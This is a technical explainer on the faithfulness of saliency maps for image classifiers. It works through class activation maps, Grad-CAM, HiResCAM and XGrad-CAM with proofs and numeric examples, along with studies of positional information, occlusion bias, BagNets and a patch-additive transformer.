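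Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether feature maps contain information about location. They froze two networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained one small convolutional layer to turn their feature maps into a fixed picture that brightens steadily from one side to the other. The picture is unrelated to the input photograph, so the layer can produce it only if the feature maps contain that information. The layer's output had a rank correlation with the picture of 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, but only 0.01 when the layer received the raw pixels. Removing the padding from VGG-16 reduced the correlation to 0.38. Some of that fall may come from disrupting a network that had trained with padding, but a larger study, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, also identified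 zero padding as the source of the location information.

Information about location can survive global average pooling. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), the researchers placed small photographs on a black canvas divided into a 7 × 7 grid. They trained a ResNet-18 that ended in global average pooling to identify which square held the photograph, and it reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the channels after pooling reduced accuracy to between 21% and 24%, depending on the type of padding, so the network had evidently learned to use different channels for different places. Because the researchers trained it to report location, the experiment shows that pooled features can carry this information, but not how much an ordinary classifier relies on it.

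A linear head after global average pooling gives each channel the same weight at every position, but the layers before it can still produce different channel values for the same wheels at the top and bottom of the image.

### Classifying every cell and hiding the object

Karjauv tested how closely cells match the image beneath them in five classifiers trained on ImageNet. EfficientNet-B0, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B are convolutional, Swin-B is a transformer, and MaxViT-B combines the two.

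Transformers let distant positions influence each other more directly. They cut the image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. For each token, a self-attention layer computes weights for the tokens that token can attend to, and adds a weighted sum of their contents to the token's own. If attention covers the whole image, a single layer can carry information about an aeroplane in one corner to the token for an empty patch of sky in the opposite corner, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers to carry information that far.

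All five networks have a last grid of 7 × 7 cells. Karjauv again read out the highest-scoring class in every cell. ImageNet supplies hand-drawn boxes around the labelled objects in its validation photographs, and any cell that overlapped a box counted as an object cell. Each network processed every photograph once unaltered, once with everything outside the boxes covered, and once with everything inside them covered. The table gives the results in percent.

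| Network | Images with the true class in at least one object cell | Object cells naming the true class | Object cells naming it, background covered | Images with the true class in a background cell | Images with it there, object covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 93.7 | 44.0 | 42.2 | 55.3 | 24.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.3 | 33.7 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 28.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 94.7 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.2 | 34.7 |
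| Swin-B | 94.2 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 89.2 | 35.8 |
| MaxViT-B | 94.8 | 77.3 | 77.1 | 90.3 | 37.9 |

In all five networks, the true class scored highest in at least one object cell in about 94% of images. This test is lenient because one correct cell is enough and a large object can overlap most of the grid. In ResNet-50, the true class scored highest in only a third of object cells, although the network classified 80.3% of whole images correctly. The true class can have the highest average score even when most cells are wrong, if the wrong cells have different top classes and the true class scores fairly well in many of them.

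Covering the background hardly changed the share of object cells that were assigned to the true class. On the whole, then, these cells could be classified correctly without the surroundings, which supports the assumption.

The background cells depended much more on other parts of the image. In Swin, at least one background cell predicted the true class in 89.2% of images, but in only 35.8% when the object was not visible. Much of the apparent evidence in the background must therefore have come from the object. For ResNet-50, the figure fell only from 34.5% to 28.7%. Karjauv attributes this difference to self-attention, which spreads information about the object across the grid, while convolutional features stay closer to their own part of the image.

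Other results in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* make the contrast less clear. EfficientNet has no self-attention between positions, yet its figure fell by more than half. The figure for a ResNet-18 that Karjauv trained separately fell from 60.8% to 14.9%, a larger proportional drop than Swin's.

Karjauv also trained linear heads on encoders pretrained without class labels, and tested them on photographs of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. With encoders trained by DINO, hiding the object lowered the figure by about 6 points for both a ResNet-50 and a transformer. With encoders from CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions, the drop was 23 points for the ResNet-50 and 16 for the transformer. Convolution alone evidently doesn't keep the evidence for an object at the object's position, as expected when receptive fields cover the whole photograph.

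Some background activity remained after the object was covered because some surroundings are good evidence for a class. With the object hidden, Swin still predicted "basketball" at background cells in 96% of that class's images, and Karjauv found that such predictions often fell on players and the court. In these cases, a bright background cell can accurately reflect what the classifier has learned.

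The gap between whole-image and cell-level results on ImageNet-A, described earlier for ResNet-50, appeared in all five networks. EfficientNet classified 3.8% of these difficult photographs correctly and had the true class in at least one cell for 30.6%. For MaxViT, the figures were 23.3% and 56.9%. ImageNet-A has no bounding boxes, so we can't tell from these results whether the matching cell lay over the object.

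Standard classifiers also have no label for "nothing here", so every patch of grass or sky is assigned one of the 1000 classes. Karjauv tried discarding cells below a threshold, but many of the misplaced predictions were confident. With one threshold rule, the share of images in which Swin predicted the true class in the background fell only from 89.2% to 85.7%, while the share of object cells classified correctly fell from 75.2% to 70.7%.

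### What covering part of an image does to a classifier

The solid rectangle that covers a region in an occlusion experiment can itself affect the classifier's output, although such experiments rely on the assumption that a covered region contributes nothing. Such rectangles are rare in training images. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16 × 16 pixel squares and found that ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first. Once they had covered a quarter of the image, the new predictions mostly had little to do with the original one.

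Researchers can remove a region more cleanly from a transformer's input, by leaving out the region's tokens instead of painting over it. A small vision transformer tested this way usually kept its original prediction or switched to a related class. Jain and colleagues also retrained the ResNet-50 on images with half the squares missing, which made its predictions much more stable.

This kind of bias could have exaggerated the drops that Karjauv measured. If covering the object pushed background cells towards unrelated classes, those cells would have stopped predicting the true class whether or not they had relied on the object. The effect may have been limited, because a filled box looks less like a crossword than scattered squares do, and covering the entire background barely affected the object cells.

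For some classes, covering the object instead increased the share of images in which a background cell of ResNet-50 predicted the true class. The share rose from 33.3% to 71.8% for the jacamar, a tropical bird, and from 33.3% to 66.7% for the garden spider. Perhaps the network relies more on the foliage or the web when the animal is covered.

Karjauv checked this on one photograph of a garden spider by using an image generator to replace the spider with more web. ResNet-50 then correctly labelled the background cells "spider web". When Karjauv placed the original covering over the same spot, some of those cells changed to "garden spider", although there was no spider beneath it. Covers of other colours had the same effect. In this image, at least, the covering itself caused the "garden spider" predictions, presumably through receptive fields that included its edges, so an occlusion test can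 produce evidence that seems to come from the image.

### BagNets: classifying from small patches

One can also build a network in which each position must depend only on the image region beneath it, rather than test whether this holds in an existing network. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) replaced most of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which take input from only one position. Each position in the last grid of the resulting BagNet depends on a patch of 9 × 9, 17 × 17 or 33 × 33 pixels, depending on the version. A linear layer scores every patch and the network averages the results, so the exact sum over positions is also a sum over small, known patches of the image. Neighbouring patches overlap, so it is not a sum over single pixels.

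In a BagNet, unlike in an ordinary ResNet-50, a high value on the map must come from the image patch at that position. Brendel and Bethge found that the highest-scoring patches for "tench", a large fish, often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. The network classified one photograph of a cleaver as "Granny Smith", an apple, because of the green edges of sliced cucumber.

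The restriction reduces accuracy less than one might expect. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, the correct label was among the top five predictions for 80.5% of ImageNet images, the same as for AlexNet. With 33 × 33 pixels, the figure rose to 87.6%, nearly matching the 87.8% Zhou and colleagues obtained with VGG and a pooled linear head. The ResNet-50 in Karjauv's experiments reached 95.1%, though differences in training may account for part of that gap. BagNets are also slower than ResNet-50, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570, because they keep a finer grid through more of their layers.

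These figures prove that small patches contain enough information to classify most ImageNet photographs. They don't prove that ordinary networks classify them that way. To find out, Brendel and Bethge tested whether changes to separate parts of an image have separate effects. If $\delta_1, \delta_2, \ldots$ are changes to regions more than one patch width apart, a BagNet's score must satisfy

$$S_c(x) - S_c\Bigl(x + \sum_j \delta_j\Bigr) = \sum_j \bigl( S_c(x) - S_c(x + \delta_j) \bigr).$$

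The left side is the drop in score from making all the changes together, and the right side is the sum of the drops from making each change alone. In the three-pixel example, erasing $p_1$ and $p_3$ together lowers the score by 1, which equals the sum of their separate drops, 0.5 + 0.5. Erasing $p_1$ and $p_2$ together also lowers it by 1, but their separate drops add up to 1.5, because both pixels feed the same position.

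For ordinary networks, Brendel and Bethge divided each image into squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour, which altered about a quarter of the image. They then correlated the two sides of the equation across images. In VGG-16, parts more than about 30 pixels apart interacted little, even though the network's theoretical receptive field is 212 pixels wide. Deeper and more accurate networks had stronger interactions. The test is weaker than the equation, since the correlation would be perfect even if the joint drop were always half the sum of the separate ones. It also uses altered images, so it has the difficulties that Jain and colleagues describe.

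Two further experiments suggest that VGG-16 behaves much like a BagNet. When an algorithm scrambled the layout of images but preserved their local textures, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, though people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. Brendel and Bethge also covered the 100 small squares, about 13% of the image, that the 17-pixel BagNet rated most important. VGG-16's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.15, compared with 0.26 for ResNet-50 and 0.37 for ResNet-152. The independence assumption is thus a fair approximation for VGG-16 and a poorer one for the deeper networks that people more often use today.

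### HiT: a transformer that adds up its patches

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) imposed a similar restriction on a transformer. Many vision transformers have a class token, an extra token that belongs to no patch and collects information for the final decision. In an ordinary transformer, attention also passes information between patches, and a small nonlinear network processes every token after each round of attention, so the information in the class token soon becomes impossible to separate by patch.

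Their Hindered Transformer, or HiT, removes both kinds of mixing. Patch tokens never read from one another, and the nonlinear network processes only patch tokens, one at a time. The class token reads from the patches in each layer and adds what it reads to a running total. Since the final classifier is linear, the class score is also a total. With a single attention unit per layer, it has the form

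$$S_c = \text{constant} + \sum_{\ell} \sum_i a_\ell(i)\, v_\ell^c(x_i),$$

where $v_\ell^c(x_i)$ is a class-specific value computed from patch $i$ alone in layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell(i)$ is the weight that the class token gives to that patch. Several units per layer simply add more terms. Adding up a patch's terms over the layers gives its value in the map, after dividing the constant evenly among the patches.

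HiT's patch contributions add up to the score, but they are not independent. The weights in each layer come from a softmax over all the patches, so changing one patch alters the weights of the others. Suppose a single layer gives equal weights of 0.5 to two patches with values 4 and 2. The patches contribute 2 and 1, so the score is 3. Removing the second patch gives the first the full weight and raises the score to 4, even though the second patch's contribution was positive. HiT keeps the content of each patch separate, but it therefore fails the strict form of the assumption, which BagNets satisfy away from the padded edges.

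HiT also loses more accuracy than its designers wanted. Without any exchange between patches, the larger version's top-ranked class was correct for 71.5% of ImageNet images. Jeanneret and colleagues raised this to 75.0% by averaging tokens in 2 × 2 blocks at two points in the network. DeiT and DeiT3, two ordinary transformers of about the same size, reached 81.1% and 83.6%. On images of 120 dog breeds, HiT reached 86.8%, against 93.4% and 94.0% for the other two. After HiT's second averaging, each token summarises 32 × 32 pixels, and the map divides the token's contribution equally among the patches in its block. This equal division is a convention, so the finer detail within a block is partly arbitrary.

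Some of this gap may be due to incomplete training, since HiT was still improving when the researchers doubled the training time. But isolation between patches seems to account for much of it. In a smaller 18-layer version, replacing the 2 × 2 averaging with 3 × 3 convolutions, which let neighbouring tokens mix, raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9% with the same amount of training. The convolutions also made it impossible to assign the contributions to separate patches.

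## Proofs of when Grad-CAM equals the class activation map and when it does not

BagNets and HiT keep an exact sum by restricting the network, which loses some accuracy. Grad-CAM draws a map for an existing network without changing it. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues proposed the method in *Grad-CAM* (2016) for networks that lack a pooled linear head. In their comparison, giving VGG-16 such a head raised the share of ImageNet photographs with a wrong top guess from 30.4% to 33.4%. Networks that write captions or answer questions about a picture need different final layers. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) still describes Grad-CAM as a standard baseline.

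### How Grad-CAM computes a map

The user picks a class and a convolutional layer, usually the last one. The network processes the photograph as usual and computes the class score $S_c$. Backpropagation, the procedure that also supplies gradients during training, then gives the gradient of $S_c$ with respect to every number in the chosen layer. For the last grid of ResNet-50, that makes 100,352 gradients. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over the $N$ positions:

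$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i)}.$$

This average takes the place of the linear weight $w_k^c$ in a class activation map. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its average gradient, adds up the channels, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$G_c(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k^c A_k(i), \qquad L_c(i) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(G_c(i)\bigr).$$

The heatmap is $L_c$ enlarged to the size of the photograph. The coefficient $\alpha_k^c$ is a channel-wide weight, meaning that it multiplies the feature map by the same value at every position.

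Selvaraju and colleagues describe $\alpha_k^c$ as a partial linearisation of the layers after the grid. They prefer the last convolutional layer because its channels respond to high-level content, such as parts of objects, and its numbers still form a spatial grid. $S_c$ can be any output that has a gradient, including the log-probability of a caption.

For classifiers, Grad-CAM uses the score before softmax. Using the probability is riskier because its gradient almost vanishes when the network is nearly certain. In an example from *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025), ResNet-18 assigned a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$ to a photograph of an axolotl, a kind of salamander. The Grad-CAM map for the score highlighted the animal, but the map for the probability did not.

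Selvaraju and colleagues clip negative values because they want to show only what raises the score, and they expect negative cells to belong mostly to other classes. To test this step, they drew a box around the bright region of each map and compared it with the labelled box around the object. Either the top guess or its box was wrong for 59.7% of images with clipping and 75.0% without it. Taking the absolute value of every gradient gave the lowest error, 58.2%. With a pooled linear head, that change would turn evidence against a class into evidence for it, so a map can do better on this test while accounting for the score less accurately.

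### Equality before a pooled linear head

With a pooled linear head, the class score is the bias plus the sum of all the products $w_k^c A_k(i)/N$. Raising $A_k(i)$ slightly therefore raises the score by $w_k^c/N$ times as much, whatever the position or the image:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i)} = \frac{w_k^c}{N}.$$

The average of $N$ identical numbers is that same number, so $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c/N$. Substituting this into the formula for the map gives

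$$G_c(i) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^c A_k(i) = \frac{M_c(i)}{N}.$$

Before clipping, Grad-CAM gives each position's exact contribution to the score. Its values add up to $S_c - b_c$, whereas the values of the class activation map average to $S_c - b_c$. The bias $b_c$ drops out because its gradient with respect to the feature maps is zero. Draelos and Carin point out that Zhou and colleagues therefore didn't need to set the bias to zero to draw their maps.

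In the earlier example with four positions and channel weights of 3 and −1, the average gradients are 3/4 and −1/4, which give

$$G_c = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

These values add up to 4, and adding the bias of 1 gives the score of 5. Clipping replaces the −1 with 0, so the values and the bias no longer add up to the score, as also happens with the class activation map.

Selvaraju and colleagues also reverse the sign of every gradient and repeat the procedure to highlight regions that count against the class. With a pooled linear head, this second map contains exactly the negative contributions that clipping removes, with their signs reversed. In the example, it is 1 at the bottom left and zero elsewhere. Subtracting it from the ordinary map restores the −1, and therefore the exact sum, unless the two maps were rescaled separately.

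*End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, 2026) presents a network that assigns a fixed group of channels to each class and computes the class's score by averaging those channels over all positions, without any learned weights at the end. The gradient of the score is therefore the same positive constant throughout the group and zero for all other channels. Averaging the feature maps in each group gives the Grad-CAM map for that class, up to a constant factor, so one forward pass yields the maps for all classes. Clipping does not change these maps because the activations are never negative. No channel can lower a class's score, at least in the final layer.

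In a ResNet, the equality also requires using the output of the last block. Each block adds its result to its input and then applies a ReLU, and the proof applies to the output after both steps. At the output of the last convolution inside the block, the gradient is zero wherever the final ReLU outputs zero. The gradient therefore differs between positions, and its average no longer equals $w_k^c/N$.

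When a network has more layers after the pooling, as MobileNetV3 does, the score still depends on each channel only through its mean, so the gradient is still the same at every position, as Cai notes. But the map's values need not add up to the score. Suppose one channel holds 4 and 0 at two positions, and the score is ReLU(mean − 1). The mean is 2 and the score is 1. The gradient is 1/2 at both positions, so Grad-CAM gives 2 and 0, which add up to twice the score. Setting the first position to zero lowers the score by only 1.

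For ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets with their usual endings, Grad-CAM and the class activation map at the last layer differ only in scaling and clipping. Draelos and Carin's objection to Grad-CAM concerns networks whose gradients vary across the grid.

### When weights differ by position

A flattened linear head has a weight for every channel at every position:

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_k^c(i)\, A_k(i).$$

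The gradient with respect to $A_k(i)$ is $w_k^c(i)$, which now depends on $i$. Averaging the gradient over $i$ therefore averages weights that the network applies at different positions.

The same two channels as before show what can go wrong:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let the head have a bias of 1 and the position weights

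$$w_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The average weights are 2 for channel 1 and −1 for channel 2, so Grad-CAM computes $2A_1 - A_2$. The table compares the result with what each position adds to the score.

| Position | Channel 1: value × weight | Channel 2: value × weight | True contribution | Grad-CAM before clipping |
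|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 × 0 = 0 | 0 × (−1) = 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Top right | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × (−1) = −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 0 × 3 = 0 | 4 × 0 = 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Bottom right | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × (−2) = −4 | 0 | 2 |

The contributions add up to 4, and the bias brings the score to 5. The top right contributes all 4, but Grad-CAM is brightest at the top left. Setting both channels to zero at the top left leaves the score at 5, because channel 1 has zero weight there and channel 2 is already zero. Setting both to zero at the top right lowers the score to 1.

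Grad-CAM's map would be exact for a different network that applied each channel's average weight at every position. That network would give this image a score of 9.

The map's total is also wrong. Its values add up to 8 before clipping, against a true total of 4. In general,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_c(i) = (S_c - b_c) - N \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{Cov}(w_k^c, A_k),$$

where the covariance is taken over positions. It is positive if a channel tends to be strong where its weight is high, and negative if it tends to be strong where its weight is low. In the example, channel 1 peaks where its weight is zero, and its covariance is −1.5. Channel 2 has a covariance of 0.5. The two add up to −1, which accounts for the surplus of 4.

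Draelos and Carin explain that multiplying a feature map by a single number keeps its pattern, or inverts the whole pattern if the number is negative. A linear head on flattened feature maps can strengthen a channel in one corner and reverse its effect in another, which no single weight for the whole channel can reproduce.

### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies gradient and activation at each position and then adds up the channels:

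$$H_c(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i)}\, A_k(i).$$

The proof that this works for a flattened linear head takes one substitution. The gradient is $w_k^c(i)$, so

$$H_c(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^c(i)\, A_k(i).$$

The network computes the score by adding these terms and the bias $b_c$, so the values of $H_c$ add up to $S_c - b_c$. In the example, $H_c$ is 4 at the top right and zero elsewhere. With a pooled linear head, the gradient is $w_k^c/N$ everywhere, so $H_c$ equals $G_c$. Both methods therefore generalise the class activation map, but only HiResCAM keeps the exact sum when the weights vary by position.

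A HiResCAM map shows the net contribution of each position, so a zero can mean either that the position contributed nothing or that its positive and negative contributions cancelled. At the bottom right of the example, channel 1 adds 4 and channel 2 subtracts 4. Without channel 2's contribution there, the score would be 9. Class activation maps have the same limitation.

Draelos and Carin used photographs of 20 kinds of object from PASCAL VOC 2012 to measure how far Grad-CAM departs from the true contributions in trained networks. Their modified ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 kept convolutional layers pretrained on ImageNet, followed by a new convolutional layer with 512 channels and the flattened linear head. They trained both networks further on 7,087 images and computed maps for 1,449 others.

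They measure the L2 distance between a map and the locations the network used, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding cells. In the four-cell example, if we clip both maps and divide each by its maximum, Grad-CAM's distance from the true contributions is 1.27. The table gives mean distances for some of the 20 classes, including the highest and lowest.

| Class | Grad-CAM, modified DenseNet-121 | Grad-CAM, modified ResNet-34 | HiResCAM, both networks |
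|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 2.80 | 3.03 | 0 |
| Bird | 2.76 | 2.69 | 0 |
| Cat | 2.24 | 2.34 | 0 |
| Dog | 1.47 | 2.57 | 0 |
| Train | 1.12 | 1.56 | 0 |
| Person | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0 |
| Sofa | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0 |

Draelos and Carin define the locations the network used by the terms of its final sum, and HiResCAM computes those same terms. The zeros for HiResCAM therefore follow from the definition, not from the experiment, and would occur for any photograph. They confirm at most that the code is correct.

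The Grad-CAM distances range from 0.63 to 3.03, so the weights in these two networks varied enough across positions to change the maps. If training had given each channel nearly equal weights at all positions, the distances would have been close to zero. It is hard to judge how serious the error is, because the comparison includes no reference value, such as the distance between two unrelated maps. The figures also do not apply to an ordinary ResNet-34 or DenseNet-121, for which the distance would be zero with either method.

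For one photograph, Draelos and Carin listed the 12 channels that contributed most to each map, and ten channels appeared in both lists. In that case, at least, the maps differed mainly in where they placed each channel's effect, and Grad-CAM covered more of the object than the network's calculation justified. Workers who compared pairs of maps usually judged Grad-CAM's to be better focused on the object, but they were judging how plausible the maps looked.

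They also show maps of chest scans from a network trained to recognise abnormalities. For two lung findings, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. The network could have learned to use the wrong organ, so anatomy can't settle which map is right, but the proof can if the network ends in a single linear layer.

Like the class activation map, HiResCAM divides the score among the cells of the last grid, not among the pixels beneath them.

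### Heads with several layers

Taimeskhanov and colleagues write out the averaged gradient $\alpha_k^c$ for heads like VGG's, which have ReLUs between several fully connected layers. For each position, they multiply the weights along every route to the class score that passes only through active units, meaning units whose ReLU has a positive input. They then add up the products and average over positions. Because different images activate different units, $\alpha_k^c$ changes from image to image.

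HiResCAM keeps part of the exact sum in such networks if the head has no biases. Multiplying all the activations by a positive number $t$ then multiplies the score by $t$, because both weighted sums and ReLUs scale in this way:

$$S_c(tA) = t\, S_c(A).$$

Functions with this property are called positively homogeneous, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) calls it well known that ReLU networks without biases compute them. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and then setting $t = 1$ gives

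$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i)}\, A_k(i) = S_c(A).$$

The left side is the sum of HiResCAM's values. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) state this result in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* for a whole network and its input pixels. When the result is applied to the head alone, only the head needs to be free of biases.

However, a position's share of this sum no longer has to equal the effect of removing the position. Suppose one channel holds $a$ and $b$ at two positions, neither of them negative, and the head computes

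$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a),$$

which is the larger of the two numbers. If $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, the score is 3. The gradient is 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, since a slight change in $b$ has no effect. The table compares several ways to credit the two positions.

| Method | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
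| Drop in score when only that position is zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 1 | 3 |

HiResCAM assigns the whole score to $a$, although removing $a$ lowers the score only from 3 to 2. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) helps to explain this by showing that, for positively homogeneous networks, multiplying gradient by input gives the same result as integrated gradients, which averages the gradient while the entire input fades in from zero. The shares therefore describe what happens when all positions fade together. As 3 and 2 shrink in proportion, $a$ remains larger and alone determines the score.

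A small change in $b$ can also rearrange the shares. When $b$ is 2.9, HiResCAM gives 3 to $a$ and nothing to $b$. Raising $b$ to 3.1 increases the score by only 0.1, but HiResCAM then gives nothing to $a$ and 3.1 to $b$. Grad-CAM's weight is 1/2 in both cases, so its map hardly changes.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is the average amount by which a position raises the score when it joins, taken over every order in which the positions could join. In the example, $a$ adds 3 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2. The Shapley values of all positions add up to the score minus the score of an empty grid. Cai proves that HiResCAM's values equal the Shapley values if one replaces the head with its first-order approximation, the weighted sum that matches the head for small changes. This approximation is exact for a flattened linear head but can fail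 for a deeper one, since emptying a position is not a small change.

Cai also defends averaging the gradients on the grounds that gradients in deep networks can be noisy or close to zero, while the activations preserve the layout of the image more reliably. The example with $a$ and $b$ shows how averaging can steady a map, but it doesn't show that averaging is better in general. In the flattened example, averaging moved the brightest cell to the wrong place even though the gradients contained no noise.

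Most real heads of this kind do have biases. VGG's has 8,192 of them in its two hidden layers. Srinivas and Fleuret extend the identity by treating each bias $b_m$ in the head as another input:

$$S_c = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i)}\, A_k(i) + \sum_m \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial b_m}\, b_m.$$

The earlier example, ReLU($a + b - 1$) with $a = b = 1$, has a bias of −1 inside the ReLU. Gradient times activation gives 1 for each position, or 2 in total, and adding the bias term of −1 gives the score of 1. This term depends on which hidden units are active, unlike the bias of a single linear layer. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) shows that the bias term stays constant until some ReLU switches on or off, which moves the input into another linear region of the network.

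Biases can even account for the entire score. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which equals 1 when $x = 2$. Its gradient there is zero because the function is constant for $x > 1$. If $x$ were the activation at a position, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would both show zero there, although setting $x$ to zero would lower the score from 1 to 0.

One could train the network without biases. "Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks" reports that this lowered accuracy on ImageNet only marginally, but recommends checking each network first, since a network without biases always outputs zero for an input of zeros. Even without biases, the shares would remain local. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that was guaranteed to highlight only the locations a network used, whatever the network's design. For sensitive applications, they recommend using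 a class activation map with a network that has a pooled linear head, or HiResCAM with any network that has a single final linear layer.

### Earlier layers

People sometimes apply Grad-CAM to earlier layers to get a finer grid. More convolutions then follow the chosen layer, and the gradient usually varies across the grid even if the network ends in a pooled linear head.

Averaging can do particular harm here because many early filters detect contrasts. Suppose an early feature map holds 0, 3 and 0 in a row. The next layer computes the difference between each number and the one before it, followed by a ReLU, and the score is the sum of the two results:

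$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_2) = 3 + 0.$$

The gradients are −1, 1 and 0, which average to zero. Grad-CAM's map is therefore zero everywhere, although the score depends on the 3 in the middle. HiResCAM gives 0, 3 and 0, which add up to the score because this network has no biases.

Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located objects progressively worse at earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps still highlighted a cat and a dog throughout the last group of blocks, but failed in earlier groups with finer grids. They attribute the decline to the features in early layers, which have smaller receptive fields and respond to local detail. Averaging gradients that cancel could produce the same decline, and we can't tell from these maps which explanation is correct.

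HiResCAM has no guarantee at earlier layers either. Networks such as ResNet-50 apply batch normalisation after each convolution, and the constants it adds act as further biases. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these constants are often much larger than the ordinary biases, so gradient times activation can be far from the score. At the input image, HiResCAM becomes the older method of multiplying each pixel by its gradient. According to Draelos and Carin, such maps look like white noise, and people can't tell one class's map from another's.

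## What later weighting rules keep of the exact sum

Most successors to Grad-CAM also multiply each feature map by one number and add up the results, and they differ mainly in how they set those numbers. Eshghi and colleagues, who review 57 papers published since 2016, describe this weighted sum as the form common to the whole family. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM all use such channel-wide weights.

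This form limits what any rule can do on a flattened linear head. The earlier example had two channels,

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and position weights that made the top right contribute 4 to the score and every other position 0. A rule that gives the channels weights $p$ and $q$ produces the map

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4p & 2p + 2q \\ 4q & 2p + 2q \end{pmatrix}.$$

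The top left is zero only if $p = 0$, and the bottom left is zero only if $q = 0$, but then the top right is zero too. So no channel-wide weights can reproduce the true contributions, though any weights with $p + q = 1/2$ give the correct total of 4.

In the pooled linear head, class $c$ again has channel weights 3 and −1 and a bias of 1, so the true contributions are 3 and 1 in the top row and −1 and 1 in the bottom row. All the maps below show values before the final clipping.

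### XGrad-CAM

Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, derive their weights from two requirements. Conservation means that the map's values add up to the class score. Sensitivity, in their version, means that the total a channel adds to the map equals the fall in the score when that whole channel becomes zero. They write down the combined error in both requirements and look for weights that make it small. Gradient times activation, summed over the grid, gives the score apart from a bias term. Fu and colleagues neglect that term and another for interactions between channels, having found both small on average at the last layer of several standard networks. This leaves

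$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i} \frac{A_k(i)}{\sum_j A_k(j)} \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i)}.$$

Grad-CAM takes an unweighted average of a channel's gradients, whereas XGrad-CAM gives more weight to positions where the channel is active. With a pooled linear head, every gradient in channel $k$ is $w_k^c/N$, so both averages equal that value and XGrad-CAM matches the class activation map up to a constant factor.

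On the flattened head, channel 1 gets (4 × 0 + 2 × 3 + 0 × 3 + 2 × 2)/8 = 1.25, and channel 2 gets −0.75. The map is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ -3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its total is 4, as it should be. But the brightest cell is the top left, which contributed nothing.

This map satisfies sensitivity exactly, and it satisfies conservation exactly apart from the final bias. Removing channel 1 lowers the score by 10, and the channel's total in the map is 1.25 × 8 = 10. Removing channel 2 raises the score by 6, and its total is −6. The two requirements fix each channel's total in the map, but not how that total is distributed over positions.

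Fu and colleagues tested the methods on the ImageNet validation images with VGG-16, whose head has several layers. On average, XGrad-CAM's total differed from the class score by 5.1% of that score, and Grad-CAM's by 30.3%. Since XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM always have the same total, HiResCAM's error must also be 5.1%, all of it due to biases after the chosen layer. The bias term was much larger in VGG-16's shallow layers.

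### Ablation-CAM and the rescaling test

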